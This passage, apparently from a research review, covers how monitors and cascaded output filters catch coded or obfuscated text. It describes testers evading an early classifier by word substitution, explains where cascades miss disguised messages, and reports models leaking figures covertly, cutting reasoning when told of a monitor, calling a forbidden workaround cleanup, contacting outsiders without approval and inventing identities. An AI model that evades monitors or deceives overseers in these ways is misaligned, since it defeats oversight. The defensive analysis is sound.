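Llama defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly when given only the term and an explanation of what in-group language is. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term, it defined 90.3% correctly. It reached 73.5% on the Stormfront terms, where giving it ten posts instead of one helped little. de Kock and colleagues suggest that this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols. Posts that use an acronym rarely show what its letters stand for, though they may show how people use it.

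The model therefore lacked information more than ability. Developers often worsen this lack of information by removing toxic text from the training data so that models don't reproduce it. Further training on posts from the forums improved smaller classifiers that detect radical content by up to 5.2 points of macro-F1, and it sometimes helped even when the posts came from an unrelated ideology.

Example posts can also mislead, because a post may use a term in its ordinary sense, as all ten did for one word. Some models failed to catch offensive terms because they refused to define them.

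Human moderators can also miss coded language. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) cites research in which many moderators from outside a targeted community struggled to recognise coded attacks on it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their own backgrounds may have led them to miss some coded restaurant reviews, so the 0.35% they found could be too low.

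Detectors that don't know how a group uses language can also produce false positives. *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that detectors often mistake harmless slang for hate speech. It proposes training a copy of a model on a community's posts and checking which words' vectors move most. A large move suggests that the community uses the word in its own way, so the detector should be less confident about that word.

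### Are language models better than the older classifiers?

Two studies compare older monitors with language models on the same texts, and the language models do better in both. *ToxiCloakCN* includes a BERT classifier in its comparison. Firoozfar and colleagues tested monitors on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained coded language. The monitors had to detect the coded language, whether or not the post was harmful.

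GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 were right on 79% to 82% of posts, and on 83% to 84% when their instructions described the 11 classes of disguise. Two older classifiers trained on labelled posts were right on 68%. Another old method, which compares words with a list of known terms, was right on 52%, less than it would have scored by always answering "no code". These older methods were simple, and a modern classifier trained on much more data might do better.

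The descriptions helped only if they were broad enough. GPT-5.4 was less accurate with two of the four older lists of disguises than with no list. Even with the best list, the three models found only 59% to 66% of the coded expressions, so they often recognised that a post was coded without finding every coded expression in it.

The losses look smaller than they used to be, though the figures come from different studies. On *HateCheck*'s English texts, Perspective's miss rate was 19 percentage points higher for misspelled hateful texts than for other hateful texts, and the better BERT model's was 27 points higher. In *SinoGlyphBench*, the miss rate rose by 6.1 points, or by 12.5 with both parts altered. VIPER's random replacements lowered a toxicity classifier's score by 30%, but only when they changed 90% of the characters.

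These numbers can't be compared directly because they come from different languages and kinds of alteration, and they measure different things. The toxicity score in the VIPER study, for instance, measured how well the classifier ranked comments, while *SinoGlyphBench* counted verdicts. A monitor that already misses many unaltered texts also has fewer left to miss when they are altered, which makes its added loss look small.

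The studies also start from different kinds of text. *SinoGlyphBench* keeps any disguise that writers had used in its "original" texts, and one of its three sources is the collection of respelled RedNote comments. Its 6.1-point drop therefore measures the effect of adding altered characters to texts that were, in some cases, already disguised. In the RedNote study, models missed between 42% and 63% of the offensive comments, but the study did not test plain versions of the same comments, so it is unclear how many the models would have missed anyway.

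The design of *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) could separate these effects. The paper pairs each toxic sentence with a neutral one, keeps both in plain and altered form, and treats recovering the original text and classifying toxicity as separate tasks. Testing people and models on both tasks with the same sentences would show how much of the remaining gap comes from reading and how much from judgement.

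## What the gap means for overseeing text written for people

How much the remaining gap matters depends on who writes a text, who has to decode it and what the overseer controls. A platform can block its users' posts but has little control over how they write. A company that runs a chatbot controls the model that writes the text. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and whoever runs one can also decide which of its messages go out.

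| | Posts on a platform | A chatbot's answers | An agent's messages to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who might disguise the text | A user | The chatbot, usually because its user asked | The agent, or someone whose instructions it follows |
| Who must decode it | Other users, often strangers | The user who asked | The recipient, who may be a stranger or an accomplice |
| What the overseer controls | Whether the post appears and who keeps an account | The model, its internal values and its answer | The model, its tools and the delivery of messages |

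Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, checks chat messages before other players see them and masks parts of some with # signs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik and Hasan recorded about 2 million messages and found masked text in 4.3% of them. They also studied 12,612 messages from 94 players whose chat Roblox had masked before. These players could see what the filter had caught, and they reworded it or spread it over several lines that each looked harmless. Readers in a live chat can also ask what a message means, so it doesn't have to be clear at first.

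A user who asks a chatbot for harmful text may also choose how to disguise it. That user already knows the code, so the answer doesn't need to include hints for reading it.

Agents already write to strangers. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email whose sender described itself as an autonomous Claude agent. The sender said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and had set up its own mail server. The email was in plain English and open about coming from an AI, but an overseer who checks only messages sent through an approved email tool would miss anything an agent sends through its own server.

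OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of agents given deliberately ambiguous instructions. GPT-6 Astra communicated with outsiders without authorisation in 1.7% of the tests, compared with 12.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the models when to ask for approval lowered these rates to 1.4% and 8.4%.

### How chatbot makers build output filters

Checking every answer with a large model would be slow and expensive, so developers often run a cheaper check on everything and a stronger one only on answers the first flags as suspicious. This design is called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, links it to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which used a fast test to discard most of the regions that didn't contain the object.

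In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may help with. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked only the answer. Testers got past the second by having the model replace sensitive words with harmless ones. The user could understand the answer, but it looked harmless by itself.

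Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a classifier that judges each answer together with the request. When people tried to get past the filters, serious failures fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. Those rates come from only 13 and 2 failures, and the new classifier cost 50% more to run. The researchers then cut the cost with a cascade:

1. A probe screens every exchange. This is a simple formula that turns the model's internal values, as it writes, into a score for harmfulness. The model has computed those values anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing.
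2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those sent on. Many false positives from the probe are acceptable because they lead only to that check. The system cost about a fortieth as much as the single classifier. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts.

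OpenAI describes a similar pair of checks for GPT-6 Astra. Fast classifiers detect whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a model trained to reason about safety policy classifies the content and blocks answers that are too risky. For higher-risk uses, the system can also pause an answer partway through if the model's internal values look suspicious, and resume it if a further check finds no harm.

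A separate monitor for agents receives their written reasoning, actions and messages, but it runs while they work and doesn't approve each step first. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. This is a particular weakness for messages to people, because a message can't be taken back once someone has read it.

### Why the weakest reader matters

In a cascade, the strong model never sees what the first check lets through. If the first check flags a share *r*₁ of harmful texts, and the second flags a share *r*₂ of those it receives, the cascade misses

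1 − *r*₁*r*₂.

Suppose the first check in a cascade flags 98% of plain harmful texts but only 60% of disguised ones, and the second check, which sees only flagged texts, catches 99% of either kind. The cascade then misses about 3% of the plain texts and 41% of the disguised ones. A perfect second check would lower the 41% only to 40%.

A frontier model's skill at reading scrambled letters is therefore weak evidence that a system will catch scrambled text if a small classifier screens it first. The same problem arises if a topic classifier doesn't recognise that a disguised text is about chemistry, or if text-recognition software passes garbled words to an excellent language model.

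The weakest reader matters less when several checks run side by side and any of them can raise a flag, as in OpenAI's first tier. If two checks catch 60% and 70% of disguised texts and their errors are independent, together they miss only 12%. But similar checks tend to make similar errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers, which helps explain why the probe and classifier work well together.

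A probe may also be a better first check for disguised answers than a small text classifier, because it doesn't rely on the finished text. A model that writes "b4ker" for "baker" on request probably still represents "baker" internally. Yang and colleagues found representations of whole words when models read them one character at a time, though this doesn't show that a probe would use them. A platform can't get this kind of evidence about a human writer.

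In an earlier version of the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's collection. This makes *r*₁ high for known attacks, but it could be much lower for a new kind of disguise.

### Must a harmful message stay legible?

A disguised message meant for a person must stay readable, and Seth and colleagues call legibility a necessary condition for altering text. This limits how much a writer can disguise the message, because heavier disguise leaves fewer people able to read it and slows down those who can.

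Fillies and colleagues define the "majority understandable modulation" point, beyond which most of the intended readers no longer understand the text. They model understanding as an S-shaped curve, so the first changes to a text confuse few readers and later ones confuse many.

However, a monitor may fail to use evidence that is obvious to human readers. People could read the shaded words in DecoyBench's large images, while six models missed nearly all of them.

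Slower reading is less of a deterrent when the message is short. Rayner and colleagues' results suggest a reading speed of very roughly 105 words a minute if the first two letters of every word are swapped, compared with 255 for normal text. A 50,000-word manual would then take about eight hours to read instead of just over three, but a 12-word message would take seven seconds instead of three. The extra four seconds might make someone scroll past a post, but they wouldn't stop someone waiting to be told a time and place.

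In a longer message, the writer can disguise only the words most likely to set off the monitor. This slows the reader only a little, but it leaves the monitor more clues than disguising the whole message would. Two people can even agree in advance that a message starting with "Hello" means yes and one starting with "Hi" means no. A monitor that doesn't know about the agreement has nothing to decode, but the writer can't use such a signal to teach the reader anything complicated.

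The argument is weaker still when readers are patient. Someone who has asked a chatbot for dangerous instructions may be willing to spend an evening decoding them, so *h*, the chance that the reader recovers the message, stays close to 1 even for text that most people would give up on. A stranger who gets an unexpected email from an agent will probably give it a few seconds. The need to keep text readable therefore limits disguise least in a chatbot's answers, more in public posts, and most in an agent's messages to strangers.

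Readers with software can decode text they couldn't read unaided, such as fully shuffled text, most of which a chatbot can restore. Software also makes ciphers practical. However, a monitor can use the same software on any disguise that doesn't depend on a secret. A secret key would keep the monitor out, but the text would look like nonsense, and an overseer who controls an AI's output can refuse to deliver anything the monitor can't read. A platform would find that rule harder to apply, because people also post serial numbers, private jokes and gibberish.

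Disguise can also make an AI's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They call the difference worrying because attackers can probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### Cleaning the text or reading the screen

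Some disguises don't make text harder for people to read. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of fraudulent business-loan emails with invisible characters inside financial words. Recipients saw normal words, but a filter searching for those words might not find them. Microsoft's count of emails with such characters rose from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, and stayed high on weekdays for about three months.

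Microsoft mainly advises normalising text before checking it. Removing known invisible characters does little damage to legitimate names and spellings, but broader normalisation does more.

Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of an email and run text recognition on it to check what the recipient sees. This works even on invisible characters that aren't on any list, but it takes more computation and depends on how accurately the software recognizes the text.

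Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, added stripes, specks and uneven shading to coursework so that students couldn't easily copy it into a chatbot. On nine university assignments, this raised the character error rate of the text-recognition program Tesseract from 2.3% to 100%, and that of GOT-OCR2, a newer model, from 30.7% to 48.1%. On school reading passages, GOT-OCR2 had the higher error rate, 90.4% compared with Tesseract's 38.8%. A monitor that relied on either program could miss a lot of text. The best vision-language models would probably do better, and strong distortion may also make the text harder for people to read.

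Text recognition also misses text on ordinary screens. Kaushik and Hasan used it to collect Roblox chat, which appears over moving scenery. In a sample they had also transcribed by hand, it recovered 71% of messages from versions of the original images and 92% after more processing.

An overseer can consider more than the text. Other parts of Microsoft's filter, such as checks on senders and links, flagged over 99% of messages without having to detect the invisible characters. A platform can similarly consider an account's history.

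### Odd writing as a signal

An overseer can also treat unusual characters as suspicious in themselves. How well this works depends on how many honest messages contain them.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Of a million messages, 100 are harmful and disguised with unusual characters. Of the 999,900 honest ones, 2% contain unusual characters for innocent reasons, such as foreign names or decorative lettering. A monitor that flags every message with unusual characters catches all 100 harmful ones and 19,998 honest ones. The share of its flags that are right is

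100 ÷ (100 + 19,998) ≈ 0.5%.

If a moderator spent ten seconds on each flagged message, finding the 100 would take 56 hours.

The odds give the same result. Before anyone checks the characters, the odds that a message is harmful are 1 to 9,999. Unusual characters are 50 times as common in harmful messages as in honest ones (100% against 2%), so finding them raises the odds to about 1 to 200. For half the flags to be right, the characters would have to be about 10,000 times as common in harmful messages, so only about 100 honest messages in the million could contain them.

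The signal is more useful for choosing which messages to pass to a stronger model. Suppose that this model catches 95% of the harmful messages it receives:

| Method | Harmful messages flagged | Honest messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag everything with unusual characters | 100 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| Stronger model checks only those, with 1% false positives | 95 | 200 | 32% |
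| Stronger model checks only those, with 5% false positives | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Stronger model checks all messages, with 1% false positives | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The third row may be more realistic than the second, because the models in *SinoGlyphBench* were more likely to flag harmless text when it contained altered characters. Even then, about one flag in 11 is correct, compared with one in 201 when altered characters alone trigger the flag. But if the stronger model checks only these messages, it will miss any text disguised with ordinary characters.

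The invisible characters in Microsoft's signal are much closer to being rare enough. The first version still flagged honest emails, because the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales contain the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those emoji, most hits were still harmless, such as emails from security researchers. Then the loan campaign began and accounted for about 96% of the hits. The signal became highly accurate because harmful emails with those characters had become much more common.

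### Rewriting before delivery

The overseer of a chatbot or an agent can also have a second model rewrite each message in plain, standard text before anyone receives it. It is safer to do this before the monitor checks the message, because the monitor then checks exactly what the recipient will read. Otherwise, the second model may decode a disguised payload that the monitor missed and deliver it in a clearer form.

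A disguised payload then either becomes plain text that the monitor can judge, or disappears because the second model doesn't understand it. The second model needs instructions to leave out or report any passage it can't read instead of copying it.

Rewriting should work against changes to letter order, letter shape and layout. Like normalisation, it doesn't help when a message relies on shared knowledge, or when the monitor reads a message correctly but misjudges it.

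A rewriter's main drawback is inaccuracy. It may change a name, a quotation or a line of code, and it would ruin many poems. A milder version would leave the wording alone and return any message with unexpected characters or spellings to the agent for correction.

Telling an agent to use standard text, except in names and quotations, could also make odd writing a better sign of a harmful message. If the share of honest messages with unusual characters fell from 2% to 0.01%, half the flagged messages in the example would be harmful, as long as harmful messages still contained such characters. When a message was wrongly flagged, the agent would usually only have to rewrite it.

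A platform can hardly rewrite its users' posts to remove disguises, because it would be publishing words under people's names that they hadn't written, and it would remove dialect and wordplay too. It can check a cleaned copy and show the original, but then the monitor checks a different text from the one people read. Masking, as on Roblox, changes less, but Kaushik and Hasan found that the meaning of masked messages was often still clear.

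### Do models disguise text without being asked?

There seems to be no published case of a model altering a message, without being told to, so that a person could read it but a monitor couldn't. Models can disguise text when told to. OpenAI asked models to follow rules in their written reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%.

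In another test, the models had a secret side task that involved leaking confidential figures, which both hid in a document. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra usually put the figures in encoded comments that stood out, while Sol used subtler places such as captions.

The closest example of unprompted disguise comes from Astra's reasoning. When OpenAI only told Astra that a monitor would check its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it. In some coding tests, it also described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI doesn't take that wording as proof of deliberate concealment, and neither case involved a message for a person. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text.

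OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged 34 responses for behaviour a user would strongly object to. That category includes using disguise to get around security controls, but OpenAI's four examples from Astra all concern access and permissions.

An agent can deceive people in ordinary language, without disguising its text. In simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers, though it often considered that the setting might not be real. To catch this kind of deception, a monitor has to judge the content of a message rather than decode it.

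The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that text isn't being disguised this way, because a monitor can't report a disguise it misses. Strong models can read most altered spelling that people read easily, and recipients would notice it too, so if it were common, someone would probably have found it. A code made of ordinary words would be much harder to detect.
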